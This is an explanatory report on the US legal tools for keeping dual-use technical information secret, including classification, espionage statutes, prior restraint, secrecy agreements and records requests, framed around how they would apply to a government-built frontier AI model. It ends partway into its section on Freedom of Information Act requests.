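# Legal tools for keeping dual-use technology secret in the United States, and their limits

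## How American law keeps technical information secret

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military or otherwise dangerous uses. Examples include nuclear reactors, encryption and the engineering of DNA. Since the First World War, the United States government has tried to keep some such technical knowledge secret under several laws, each written for a problem of its time. If a federal agency now built a frontier model, an AI model among the most capable of its time, which law would it use to keep companies, foreign states and private citizens from obtaining the model or learning how to make another?

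American law probably relies on several tools at once to keep technical information secret, because no single secrecy law covers all dangerous technology. The most familiar tool is classification, in which an authorised official marks information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret under an executive order. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes the rules as a mixture of executive orders, public laws and administrative directives. The criminal law behind them is also spread across several statutes, none of which makes every unauthorised disclosure of protected government information a crime, as Mulligan and Elsea (2023) point out in *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information*.

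Other tools cover particular subjects or transactions. The Atomic Energy Act makes data on nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets a defence agency have the Patent Office withhold a patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention. Export controls require a licence before certain technology goes to foreigners. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models. The department most likely relied on export controls, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). It lifted the restrictions on 30 June, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

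In *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, Quist calls the atomic energy statutes of 1946 and 1954 the only ones by which Congress set up a programme to restrict the spread of information. That count is narrow, since the 1951 patent statute also stops people from disclosing information, though it applies to individual patent applications. Nothing like the nuclear rule exists for computing, biology or AI.

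### Insiders and outsiders

Who created the information and who holds it now usually determine which tool the government can use. An insider is a person who got the information through government employment, a contract or a security clearance. An outsider is a person or firm that owes the government no duty of secrecy and found or received the information independently.

The Pentagon Papers affair of 1971, described in Kobrick's *The Pentagon Papers in the Federal Courts* (2019), involved both an insider and outsiders. A Pentagon task force wrote the papers, a 47-volume history of American involvement in Vietnam, between 1967 and 1969, and the government classified them Top Secret. Daniel Ellsberg, the insider, had written much of the section on the Kennedy administration. In 1969, while working at the RAND Corporation, a think tank close to the Pentagon, he began photocopying the study there.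 He gave the copies to a reporter from *The New York Times* in March 1971, and a federal grand jury indicted him for theft and espionage. The government also asked for court orders to stop the outsiders, the *Times* and *The Washington Post*, from publishing the papers, but the U.S. Supreme Court refused to grant the orders in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971).

Ellsberg also went free, but because of government misconduct rather than his rights. A White House unit had broken into his psychiatrist's office and the FBI had illegally recorded his conversations, so the trial judge dismissed the charges in May 1973, before a jury decided whether he had committed a crime.

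The government has less control over information that an outsider works out alone than over its own information in the hands of newspapers. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*, a 1980 report by the House Committee on Government Operations, quoted the rule then in force under President Carter's executive order. Officials could classify the product of private research only if it drew on classified information that the developer had already seen, or after the government acquired a proprietary interest in it. The rule did not protect inventors who applied for patents, whom the military's patent reviewers called "John Does". An inventor could publish without ownership protection, or apply for a patent and risk a secrecy order. Nuclear weapons data is the other exception, because the Atomic Energy Act covers it regardless of who creates it.

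If government staff and contractors built a model, only insiders would have access to it at first. The harder cases are a newspaper that receives a leaked copy and a company that independently develops the same training method.

### Four things a government can do

People often conflate four different legal acts when they talk about making a technology secret, and the government may have the power to do one but not another.

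The government can decline to release technical information it holds without suing anyone. In his concurring opinion in *New York Times Co. v. United States*, Justice Potter Stewart described protecting confidential defence information as the executive's own duty, to carry out through its own regulations. The Freedom of Information Act of 1966 lets the public request records, so the government needs a ground for refusing. A refusal does not stop people outside the government from disclosing what they know, and it does nothing about copies that have already left the government's control.

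The government can punish disclosure afterwards, but only under a criminal statute that fits the facts, and Congress has worded these statutes inconsistently. One section of the criminal code makes it a crime to publish classified information about codes and communications intelligence. Another section covers national defence information generally and applies to anyone who "communicates" it to a person not entitled to receive it. In 1971, judges disagreed about whether "communicates" includes printing the information in a newspaper. Justice William Douglas thought it did not, because Congress had written "publishes" into neighbouring sections and left it out of this one.

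American law can forbid publication in advance. Lawyers call this a prior restraint, as distinct from punishment after publication. It is usually an injunction, and anyone who disobeys it is in contempt of court, even if the publication would have broken no other law.

The government can also forbid the research itself, but American law has hardly ever done so outright. On Quist's reading, even the Atomic Energy Act does not stop a private person from generating secret nuclear data, only from passing it to people without authority to receive it. A person could in principle discover something and then have no right to possess it. In the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission, then in charge of nuclear matters, asked four companies to stop private work on gas centrifuges for enriching uranium, and they did. All four already held government permits for access to secret data, which must have made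 the request harder to refuse than it would be for a company without such a permit.

### Prior restraint and the courts

Of the four acts, courts are most hostile to the order against publishing. The leading case concerned a newspaper rather than technology. Minnesota passed a law in 1925 that let a judge shut down any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. The county attorney in Minneapolis used it against *The Saturday Press*, which had published nine issues in the autumn of 1927. The paper had accused the police chief of graft and dealings with gangsters, and the county attorney himself of doing too little about crime. The trial court barred the publisher, Near, from putting out any such paper under any name. To publish again, he would have had to satisfy a judge that his charges were true and that he had printed them with good motives.

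The U.S. Supreme Court struck the law down in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that the main purpose of press freedom was to prevent restraints before publication. Officials could still sue a newspaper for libel, and the state could still prosecute it. Hughes drew on the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone, who held that a free man could publish any opinion but had to take the consequences if it was unlawful.

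Hughes allowed for exceptions. He thought no one would question the government's power in wartime to stop a publication that revealed when troopships would sail or how many soldiers were stationed where. But he found that none of the exceptions applied to the case before him. The troop-movements exception therefore began as an aside in a dispute about police corruption, and the Court did not have to define its scope.

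In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop publication of the Pentagon Papers under the national security exception that the Supreme Court had described in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). The *Times* ran its first article on 13 June, the government sued two days later, two appeals courts disagreed on 23 June, and the Supreme Court ruled against the government on 30 June, by six votes to three. In a short unsigned opinion, the Court said that there is a "heavy presumption" that any prior restraint is unconstitutional, that the government carries a "heavy burden" of justifying one, and that it had not met that burden.

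The Court as a body did not define the burden. All nine justices wrote separately, and the six in the majority had different reasons:

- Hugo Black and William Douglas thought that the First Amendment ruled out such injunctions against the press altogether.
- William Brennan would have required proof that publication must "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something comparable to endangering a troopship already at sea. He was willing to suppose that the same might hold in peacetime for information that would set off a nuclear holocaust, but the government had not even alleged that.
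- Potter Stewart, joined by Byron White, asked whether disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people.
- Thurgood Marshall held that the executive could not obtain such an order without a statute from Congress.

The three dissenters, Warren Burger, John Marshall Harlan and Harry Blackmun, objected mainly to the haste and wanted to give the government more time to make its case.

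People usually quote Stewart's sentence as the test, though only two justices signed it. It requires harm that is certain and close at hand as well as serious. Stewart believed that the executive was right about the danger of some of the documents, and White was confident that publication would do substantial damage, but both still voted for the newspapers. A sailing date can meet that standard, because an enemy submarine can act on it within days. Technical knowledge fits the standard less well, because someone has to read it, gather materials and build something before any harm follows.

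The Pentagon Papers case left open whether the Supreme Court would allow an injunction to protect a technical secret if a statute authorised one. Justice Douglas noted that the papers were all history, with nothing more recent than 1968. The government also had no statute authorising an injunction, and Justices White, Stewart and Marshall all gave weight to its absence. *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) involved both a technical secret and such a statute, and Judge Warren, a federal trial judge, stopped a magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb.

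White also warned the press that the government's failure to get an injunction did not mean it would fail to get a conviction. He thought newspapers could be prosecuted under the espionage laws for publishing the documents, even though he had voted to let them do so.

### What there is to keep secret about a model

An AI model is several secrets, and they escape in different ways.

- The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and with its architecture they are enough to run it. They sit in a file. Anyone who copies the file has the model, with no need to understand how its makers produced it. A rival who trains a model from scratch will end up with different numbers, so these exact weights get out only through a leak, a theft or a release.
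- Training techniques are know-how. Staff carry them in their heads to the next job, and other researchers can find them independently. The Navy's patent lawyer drew the same line between product and recipe in 1950, in testimony that the House Committee on Government Operations retold. He could hand anyone a barrel of the Navy's anti-fouling paint and defy them to copy it in a reasonable time, but a patent application for it was "a book which tells the complete story".
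- Test results tell a rival what works. In 1940 American physicists withheld a report that graphite would make an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German physicists made a faulty measurement of their own, gave up on graphite and spent the war short of heavy water, the alternative. Quist thinks that the American figures might have changed the German programme significantly.
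- Outputs are the answers, computer code and designs that the model produces. The agency can hardly use the model without showing them to somebody, and an output may be dangerous in itself even when nothing about the model's construction is.
- The fact that the model exists is a secret too, because it shows competitors that the thing is possible. Few people even in the highest levels of government knew the purpose of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, until the attack on Hiroshima in August 1945. From that day the whole world knew that a bomb would work.

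A law that guards documents may do well with the weights and badly with the techniques.

### Five questions for any secrecy tool

These tools are so different that it helps to compare them by asking the same questions about each. The injunction the government sought in 1971 is one example of how those questions can be answered.

1. What triggers it? Some secrecy starts with an official's decision, some with a patent filing, and some with the nature of the information alone. The *Times* fell silent because a judge, Murray Gurfein, signed a temporary order on 15 June, after the paper had printed three articles.
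2. Whom does it bind? Gurfein's order bound the *Times*. The *Post* had obtained its own copy and began a series on 18 June, so the government had to sue again in another city.
3. What sanction stands behind it? For an injunction it is contempt of court. Under the Minnesota law in *Near*, that meant a fine of up to $1,000 or as much as a year in the county jail.
4. How does the secrecy end? It may lapse on a date, or last until an official or a court lifts it. The restraint on the *Times* lasted about two weeks, through the appeals, and ended with the Supreme Court's ruling.
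5. Where does it fail? Ellsberg was in hiding by then and arranged for further copies to reach other newspapers. White doubted that an order against any of them could still prevent much of the damage.

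## Classification by executive order

Most government secrets begin when an official decides that releasing a piece of information would harm the country. President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which replaced President Clinton's 1995 order, sets the rules for that decision. An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch. Congress does not vote on it, and a later president can rewrite it.

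Executive Order 13526 was still in force in early December 2026. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises classification, took part in White House talks on reforming the system, but they led to no new policy, according to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). In ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026), its director, Michael Thomas, still treated the order as the source of the rules. ISOO's list of notices, which runs to November 2026, shows no amendment or replacement.

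### Four conditions

An official may classify new information only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. The official has original classification authority, the power to make information secret for the first time.
2. The government owns the information or controls it, or someone produced it by or for the government.
3. The information concerns at least one of eight listed subjects.
4. The official determines that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

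Few people have original classification authority, the power to decide that information should be classified. The president, the vice president and agency heads have it, and they can delegate it in writing to named officials or posts. For fiscal year 2024, 19 agencies reported 1,661 delegations to the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO): 694 for Top Secret, 963 for Secret and four for Confidential. ISOO thinks many of these officials do not need the authority. At one agency, four people had it, and none had made a classification decision in nearly 15 years. An employee, contractor or grantee who lacks the authority but comes across information that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the right agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

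The eight subjects are broad. They include weapons systems, intelligence and cryptology, weapons of mass destruction, the vulnerabilities and capabilities of infrastructure, and "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security". Almost any dual-use technology fits under that last heading, so the subject list rarely prevents a technical discovery from being classified.

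The ownership condition gives outsiders much more protection. Obama's order omits the rule on private research in President Carter's order, so outsiders have to rely on the general wording about ownership, production and control. It also doesn't define "control", which Clinton's order defined as the originating agency's authority to regulate access to the information. An agency's argument that a licence or regulation gives it control over a company's data would look weak if the company had no government ties, because the order provides sanctions only for federal employees and for contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees. These sanctions range from a reprimand to dismissal and loss of access. Criminal penalties for leaks come from separate statutes.

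The damage test is fairly easy to meet. An official with a stamp needs only a reasonable expectation of damage, not the certainty that Potter Stewart required for an injunction against a newspaper, and harm to foreign relations counts. The expected harm also sets the level:

- Confidential information could cause damage.
- Secret information could cause serious damage.
- Top Secret information could cause "exceptionally grave damage".

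An official who has significant doubt about whether to classify information must leave it unclassified, and one who is in doubt about the level must choose the lower one. Nobody can enforce either rule in court, because the order creates no rights against the government.

Once information is classified, a person may see it only if they have a clearance (formally, a favourable decision on eligibility), have signed a nondisclosure agreement and need to know the information for government work.

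### How one decision spreads

Most classified documents come from people with no original classification authority. An analyst who summarises a Secret report has to mark the summary Secret. This is derivative classification, and it covers anyone who paraphrases or restates classified information, or puts it into a new form. Agencies help by writing classification guides that list the elements of a programme and the level and duration of secrecy for each.

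In 2017 officials made 58,501 original classification decisions and about 49 million derivative ones, or more than 800 derivative decisions for each original one. These are the latest government-wide counts. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) stopped reporting them because the agencies' figures were so poor, as Lauren Harper explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*.

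A vague classification guide can lead to mistakes in thousands of documents. In fiscal year 2024, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) examined nine guides from the Commerce Department, the State Department and the military research agency DARPA, and eight fell short of the order's requirements. Two failed to give a level for each element of information. Three gave no specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the reader. Inspectors also checked 161 classified documents at five agencies and found errors in 34% of them. The most common error was a missing list of sources, so the error rate is a better measure of careless paperwork than of unnecessary secrecy.

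Officials can also classify a compilation of individually unclassified facts if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the order's tests. For example, fuel purchases, spare-parts orders and leave calendars might each be harmless but together show when a squadron will deploy. The ownership condition still applies, so a journalist who assembled the same picture from public records would not be holding classified information.

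### Contractors

The National Industrial Security Program, which President George H. W. Bush set up in 1993, applies the classification rules to private companies, which do much of the government's secret work. A company that needs classified information for a contract must first get a facility clearance, for which the government examines its owners, its managers and any foreign influence over it. The company signs a security agreement, and its employees get individual clearances. Each classified contract comes with a specification listing which information is classified and at what level. The company's staff mark their own work derivatively, as federal employees do.

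The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency oversees how contractors handle secrets under an estimated 90 to 95% of the government's classified contracts, according to HSToday's *GAO*, a summary of a review by Congress's auditors. A company that breaks the rules can lose its clearance and, as a result, its classified work.

Under this arrangement, a company voluntarily agrees to secrecy in return for a contract, and a company that never signs one has no obligations under the programme. A company's research for the Air Force may be Top Secret while a product that it developed with its own money, without using classified information, stays outside the system.

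### What officials may not classify

The order forbids officials to classify information, or to keep it classified, in order to:

- conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error;
- prevent embarrassment to a person, organisation or agency;
- restrain competition;
- prevent or delay the release of information that does not need protection for national security.

Whether an agency has broken these bans depends on its motive, which is hard to prove. Suppose an agency classifies a manufacturing process, leaving one contractor without rivals. The agency breaks the rule if it acted to protect the contractor, but not if it acted to keep the process from a foreign military, even though competitors suffer equally. An official who can describe a plausible harm to national security can usually defend the decision.

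Another rule forbids the classification of "basic scientific research information not clearly related to the national security". It protects much of astronomy and pure mathematics, but gives little protection to basic research with an obvious military use, because an agency can easily argue that such research is clearly related to national security.

Officials who knowingly, wilfully or negligently classify information in violation of the order face the same range of sanctions as those who leak classified information. These sanctions do not seem to be a serious deterrent, since Harper's proposals for the Knight First Amendment Institute include financial penalties for the leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify and cash awards for staff who successfully challenge a classification.

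### Time limits and reclassification

An official who makes an original classification decision must set a date or event that will end the secrecy. If the official cannot settle on an earlier one, the default is ten years, which the official can extend to 25 for more sensitive information. Human intelligence sources and "key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction" are exempt from these limits.

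A classified record with permanent historical value loses its classification automatically at the end of the year in which it turns 25, even if nobody has reviewed it. Agency heads can exempt information in nine categories. The most important for technology cover information that would help someone build weapons of mass destruction, would impair American code systems, or would impair the use of state-of-the-art technology in an American weapon. Exempted records generally reach further deadlines at 50 and 75 years, but an appeals panel can approve exemptions even then. In August, ISOO (2026) published a new list of the exemptions the panel has approved at each of the three deadlines. The order forbids indefinite classification, but these exemptions can keep a small set of secrets classified almost indefinitely.

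The automatic deadlines have also slipped. One set by the George W. Bush administration did not take effect in 2009, and the Federation of American Scientists' *New Executive Order Aims to Avoid Declass Deadline* questioned whether new deadlines would mean much if officials could extend them almost at will. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 wanted a 7,000-word summary of the president's intelligence briefings and 17 interview transcripts made public, but they remain classified. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) called for their release. The board, which can only advise, was still urging this in September 2026, according to *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* (brogers, 2026).

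Secrecy can also end suddenly. In July 2026 President Trump said that Pulte, his acting director of national intelligence, could declassify "whatever" he wanted (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants*). Under the order, the director can declassify intelligence sources and methods after consulting the agency concerned. A former official warned that careless releases could expose cyber exploits and get people killed. Classification can protect a technology for decades only if no president in that period allows its release.

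Information stays classified after a leak, even if a newspaper has printed it. Once the government has officially declassified and released information, the order makes it hard to classify again. The agency head must personally approve each reclassification in writing, document by document, as necessary to prevent "significant and demonstrable damage". The agency must also be able to recover the information "without bringing undue attention" to it, which might be possible for a single paper file in a reading room but hardly for a computer file that thousands of people have downloaded. The agency must report the reclassification to the national security adviser and ISOO, and ISOO's director must also approve it if the National Archives has already made the documents available.

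An agency can classify information even after someone requests it under the Freedom of Information Act, if the information has never been officially released. A senior official must direct the decision for each document.

### Challenging a classification

People with authorised access who think a classification is improper are "encouraged and expected" to challenge it, and the order requires agencies to protect them from retribution. If the agency does not answer a challenge within 120 days, or an internal appeal within 90, the challenger can go to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel under the regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile.

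Members of the public can request a mandatory declassification review. They must describe the document well enough for the agency to find it, which is difficult if its existence is secret, and the agency may refuse to confirm or deny that it has the document. Companies cannot use this procedure with intelligence agencies, which accept such requests only from citizens and permanent residents.

Both routes lead to the same panel of senior officials from the State, Defense and Justice Departments, the National Archives, the office of the Director of National Intelligence and the national security adviser's staff. The CIA can join for cases about its own information. An agency head who loses can appeal to the president, and the information stays classified in the meantime. Officials from other parts of the executive branch therefore review an agency's decision, and several of them represent agencies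 that also have secrets to protect.

The panel also had a backlog of more than 1,200 appeals in August 2026, more than half of them there because an agency had missed a deadline, according to ISOO. On 17 August, Thomas signed new procedures, which ISOO (2026) issued as a binding notice. The panel can now vote to send a neglected case back to the agency for an expedited review. Agencies must also treat the panel's decisions as precedents and update their classification guides to match.

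The second change could matter more, because a correction to a guide affects every document later marked from it. Sending cases back may only move the backlog to the agencies. An agency that has ignored a request for a year gets another year after notice of the vote, so a requester could wait well over two years for a first answer.

None of these routes helps someone who accepts that the information meets the tests but thinks the public should have it anyway. The order lets an agency head declassify information in "exceptional cases" where the public interest outweighs the damage. But the decision is at the official's discretion, and the Federation of American Scientists' *On Declassification of "Properly Classified" Information* (2016) pointed out that there is no formal way to raise the question.

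The missing counts make it impossible to say precisely how often the limits constrain agencies. The ownership condition probably matters most, because an agency has no practical way to apply the order to people who have never dealt with the agency. Inside the government, the limits depend largely on officials policing themselves and one another, and the backlog suggests that they do so slowly.

### Fundamental research

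In the early 1980s, officials worried that the Soviet Union was learning too much from open American science, and some agencies wanted to control unclassified university research. President Reagan settled the question in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189, which defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly. The definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production, whose results companies or governments ordinarily restrict.

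Under the directive, the products of federally funded fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the agency must use classification. Before awarding a grant or contract, it must decide whether classification is appropriate, and it must review the work periodically afterwards. It may not place other restrictions on the conduct or reporting of unclassified fundamental research unless a statute provides for them. The George W. Bush administration confirmed the policy in November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks.

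An agency can still classify fundamental research that meets the order's tests, although people sometimes read the directive as a promise that university science will stay open. The directive rules out restrictions short of classification, such as an informal demand that a professor delay a paper or keep foreign students out of an unclassified project. Its exception for statutes leaves room for export controls. Because the definition of fundamental research depends on whether scientists ordinarily publish the results, a university that lets a sponsor veto publication may lose the protection. The directive does not cover privately funded research.

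### One discovery in three places

Suppose a chemist discovers a cheap coating that makes aircraft much harder to see on radar.

If the researcher who developed the coating works at the Naval Research Laboratory, the government produced the information and the order plainly applies. If an existing classification guide on stealth technology covers the coating, she marks her notes according to the guide from the first day. If no guide covers it, she protects the notes and sends them to an official with original classification authority. That official might classify them as Secret, on the ground that an adversary's use of the coating would do serious damage to national security. The notes could stay classified for 25 years, or longer if the coating is still state-of-the-art technology in an American weapon. She cannot publish or take the notes to another job, though she will still know how to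 make the coating.

Now suppose she is a professor with a grant from the National Science Foundation. In its standard conditions, the foundation assumes that the results will be unclassified and asks researchers to notify it if they come to suspect otherwise. If she notifies it, an agency has 30 days to decide whether to classify the work. The agency could argue that she produced the work for the government, but the university would normally own the invention, and a grant supports research rather than buying a product. The agency's position would be stronger if it had planned for secrecy before making the award, as Reagan's directive requires. If she doesn't suspect that the polymer is sensitive and publishes the recipe, she has disclosed nothing classified. Classifying the recipe later could require federal employees to handle it as a secret, but it would not bind the journal's readers.

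If she works for a paint company that paid for the research itself and used no classified information, no official can classify the coating under the order. The government can ask the company to keep quiet or offer to buy the rights. It can also give the company a classified contract to develop the coating, and the new work would be secret because it was produced for the government. Customers would still know what the company had already told them. The order would cover her new recipe if she had learned the key step on an earlier Navy contract, because the recipe would then contain information that was already classified. Otherwise the government must rely on other laws, such as a secrecy order if the company applies for a patent or a licence requirement if it wants to sell the coating abroad.

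## Enforcing classification on insiders, publishers and records requests

The government enforces secrecy through workplace discipline under Executive Order 13526, contracts with people who see secrets, and a 1917 criminal law. It also uses exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act to withhold records that the public requests. Secrecy is hardest to enforce against a newspaper that receives a leak, because its editors have not signed a secrecy contract.

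### Secrecy agreements

According to the Cato Institute, the CIA pioneered the use of employment contracts to protect secrets, partly because leak prosecutions are hard to win. Victor Marchetti signed one when he joined the agency in 1955, promising not to divulge classified information without written permission. He became executive assistant to the deputy director and resigned in 1969. He then published a novel and a critical magazine article, and in March 1972 he offered *Esquire* and six other publishers an article about his experiences. The CIA sued, and a federal judge granted an injunction on 19 May.

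In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, upheld the injunction but narrowed it. Marchetti had to submit his writing about intelligence to the CIA, which had 30 days to respond. The agency could block only classified information that he had learned at work and that the government had not officially disclosed. To challenge a deletion, he had to sue the CIA.

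A year earlier, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. Marchetti lost because, unlike the newspapers, he had promised secrecy in return for access.

Marchetti next wrote a book with John Marks, who had made a similar promise at the State Department. The CIA demanded 339 deletions and later reduced that to 168, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence*. The publisher, Alfred A. Knopf, sued alongside Marchetti and Marks and published the book in 1974 with blank spaces in place of the deleted passages.

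The trial judge wanted evidence that an authorised official had classified each item, and found it for fewer than 30 of the 168. The Fourth Circuit sided with the government on appeal in *Alfred A. Knopf, Inc. v. Colby* (1975). Chief Judge Clement Haynsworth told the trial judge to presume that officials had done their job properly, so that information in a classified document normally counted as classified. He also held that the authors could not repeat a secret just because the press had reported it, since a foreign government learns more from a former official's confirmation than from a reporter's guess. Knopf could not print the missing passages either, although it had made no promise of secrecy, because its text came from two men who had made one.

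The leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Snepp v. United States* (1980), concerned a book that the government conceded, for the purposes of the lawsuit, contained no classified information. When Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968, he promised to keep classified information secret and to publish nothing about the agency without its approval. In 1977 he published *Decent Interval*, about the agency's work in South Vietnam, after misleading officials into thinking he would submit the manuscript.

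Six justices ruled against Snepp without hearing oral argument. They upheld an order requiring him to submit future manuscripts for review and imposed a constructive trust on his profits, which meant he had to hand them over to the government. He had already received about $60,000 in advances. They thought he had broken his promise by skipping the review, whatever the book contained. The CIA's director had testified that foreign sources were breaking off contact because of such books. The majority thought that nominal damages would deter nobody and that a jury trial over punitive damages might force the CIA to reveal more secrets.

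Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall, objected that neither a statute nor the contract provided for taking the profits. He also argued that the agreement existed to protect confidential information and that Snepp had revealed none.

Snepp's consent was important to the majority's reasoning, but perhaps not essential. In a footnote, the majority wrote that the CIA could have imposed reasonable restrictions on its employees even without an express agreement. In another, it assumed that the CIA would have to seek an injunction if it could not agree with an author about deletions, whereas the Fourth Circuit had put the burden of going to court on Marchetti.

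*Prepublication Review and the Quicksand Foundation of Snepp*, published in Just Security, calls the modern review system a slow, arbitrary and unconstitutional prior restraint on the speech of millions of people. Five former public servants made a similar argument in *Edgar v. Haines*, but the Fourth Circuit rejected it in 2021 and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

The standard nondisclosure agreement for people with clearances, Form 312, covers information for as long as it remains classified, whether or not it is marked, and assigns to the government any earnings from unauthorised disclosure. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence also sign a form requiring review before publication. The same rules apply to engineers. Danny Stillman, a former Los Alamos intelligence official, visited Chinese nuclear weapons sites in the 1990s and wrote a book about them. He spent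 years in court over passages the government would not clear.

Taking an author's profits does little to deter someone who gives a secret away for free. An injunction also has to come before copies circulate. In June 2020 the Justice Department tried to stop a memoir by John Bolton, President Trump's former national security adviser, after he moved to publish it without final clearance. Judge Royce Lamberth thought Bolton had probably broken his agreements but refused the injunction, because the publisher had already shipped hundreds of thousands of copies.

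### Criminal charges

Congress passed the Espionage Act more than 20 years before presidents began classifying information by executive order. The Act's main sections therefore protect information relating to the national defence, whether or not anyone has classified it. Congress added Section 798, on codes and communications intelligence, in 1950.

| Section of the criminal code | Conduct | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum sentence per count |
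|---|---|---|---|
| 793(d) and (e) | Giving defence information to someone not entitled to receive it, or keeping it unlawfully. Part (d) covers people with authorised possession, part (e) everyone else | The defendant acted wilfully. If the information was not in a document or other object, the defendant also had reason to believe that it could injure the United States or help a foreign nation | 10 years |
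| 793(f) | Allowing the loss, theft or removal of defence information | Gross negligence by someone who lawfully held it, or failure to report a known loss | 10 years |
| 794(a) | Giving defence information to a foreign government or its agents | Intent or reason to believe that it would injure the United States or help a foreign nation | Life, or death in some cases |
| 798 | Disclosing or publishing classified information about codes, cryptographic devices or communications intelligence | The defendant acted knowingly and wilfully, and the information was classified at the time | 10 years |

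In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court read "national defense" to include military establishments and related preparations, which is broad enough to cover much technology. But for an espionage conviction, the government must have kept the information secret. Edmund Heine had compiled reports on the American aircraft industry for a German car company from magazines, newspapers and conversations with people in the business. In 1945 an appeals court overturned his espionage conviction because anyone willing to do the work could have collected the same facts.

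A classification marking is therefore useful evidence under Section 793, but it does not settle the case. In the 1980s Samuel Morison, a naval intelligence analyst, sent *Jane's Defence Weekly* secret satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier under construction. He argued that the law applied to spies, not to people who talk to the press. The Fourth Circuit upheld his conviction in 1988. The trial judge had told the jury that to convict, it must find that the government had closely held the information and that disclosing it could damage the United States or be useful to an enemy.

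Neither a good motive nor a trivial one is a defence. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman who shared classified documents with an online chat group, pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 15 years in prison in 2024.

Prosecutors must also consider what a trial will reveal. William Colby, a former CIA director, complained in a letter introduced at Snepp's trial that proving a leak could require the government to confirm the secret in open court or reveal more details. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 reduced the problem by letting judges approve summaries in place of secret documents, but a defendant must still get a fair chance to answer the charge.

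Section 798 makes the prosecution's task easier because prosecutors need not show that a disclosure could do any harm, and it expressly covers anyone who "publishes" the information. In June 1942, the *Chicago Tribune* printed a story suggesting that the Navy knew the Japanese fleet's plans before the Battle of Midway. A grand jury declined to indict the paper after the Navy refused to explain how the story endangered its codebreaking. Under Section 798, prosecutors would not have to show that danger. However, the section covers only a few subjects, and most dual-use technology has nothing to do with codes or intercepted communications.

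### Publishers who receive a leak

As written, Section 793(e) appears to cover a reporter with a leaked document, because it applies to people who hold defence information without authority. But the government has never convicted a traditional newspaper under the Espionage Act, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether the First Amendment would allow such a conviction.

The closest Supreme Court decision arose from a teachers' pay dispute in Pennsylvania. An unknown person intercepted a mobile phone call in which a union president told the union's negotiator, Gloria Bartnicki, that they might have to blow off school board members' front porches. A local opponent of the union found the tape in his mailbox and gave it to Frederick Vopper, a radio host, who broadcast it. Federal law prohibited anyone from disclosing a call they knew, or had reason to know, had been illegally intercepted.

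In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the First Amendment protected Vopper's broadcast of an illegally intercepted conversation. Vopper had played no part in the interception, obtained the tape lawfully, and broadcast truthful information on a matter of public concern. Justice Stevens, writing for the Court, reasoned that the usual way to deter illegal interception is to punish the person who does it.

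A newspaper with a leaked government document could make the same argument. Prosecutors could reply that national defence matters more than the privacy of a phone call, and that Section 793(e) makes it unlawful even to keep the document. Two of the six justices in the majority, Stephen Breyer and Sandra Day O'Connor, also stressed that the callers had been discussing violence and had little legitimate interest in keeping that private. Stevens left open whether the ruling would protect someone who disclosed trade secrets. A newspaper article about a secret weapons programme fits the ruling much better than technical data that lets readers build the weapon.

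Neither of the two prosecutions that could have settled the matter produced an appeals court ruling on the First Amendment. In 2005 the government charged Steven Rosen and Keith Weissman, pro-Israel lobbyists without security clearances, with conspiring to receive defence information from officials and pass it on to journalists and diplomats. The trial judge held that the Espionage Act could apply to outsiders, but he set a demanding standard for proving what the two men knew and intended. Prosecutors dropped the case in 2009.

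In 2019 the government indicted Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, on 17 Espionage Act counts, three of which were for publishing documents online. He pleaded guilty to a single conspiracy count in June 2024, and the judge sentenced him to the roughly five years he had already spent in a British prison. The case shows that the Justice Department is willing to charge a publisher, but his plea set no precedent on whether such a charge is constitutional.

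Investigators can also pressure reporters without charging them. In January 2026, FBI agents searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter, and seized her devices while investigating a government contractor suspected of taking classified documents.

### Records requests

Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request an agency's records without giving a reason, and the agency normally has 20 working days to respond. If it refuses, the requester can sue the agency, which must then justify each deletion in court under one of nine exemptions and release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt material.

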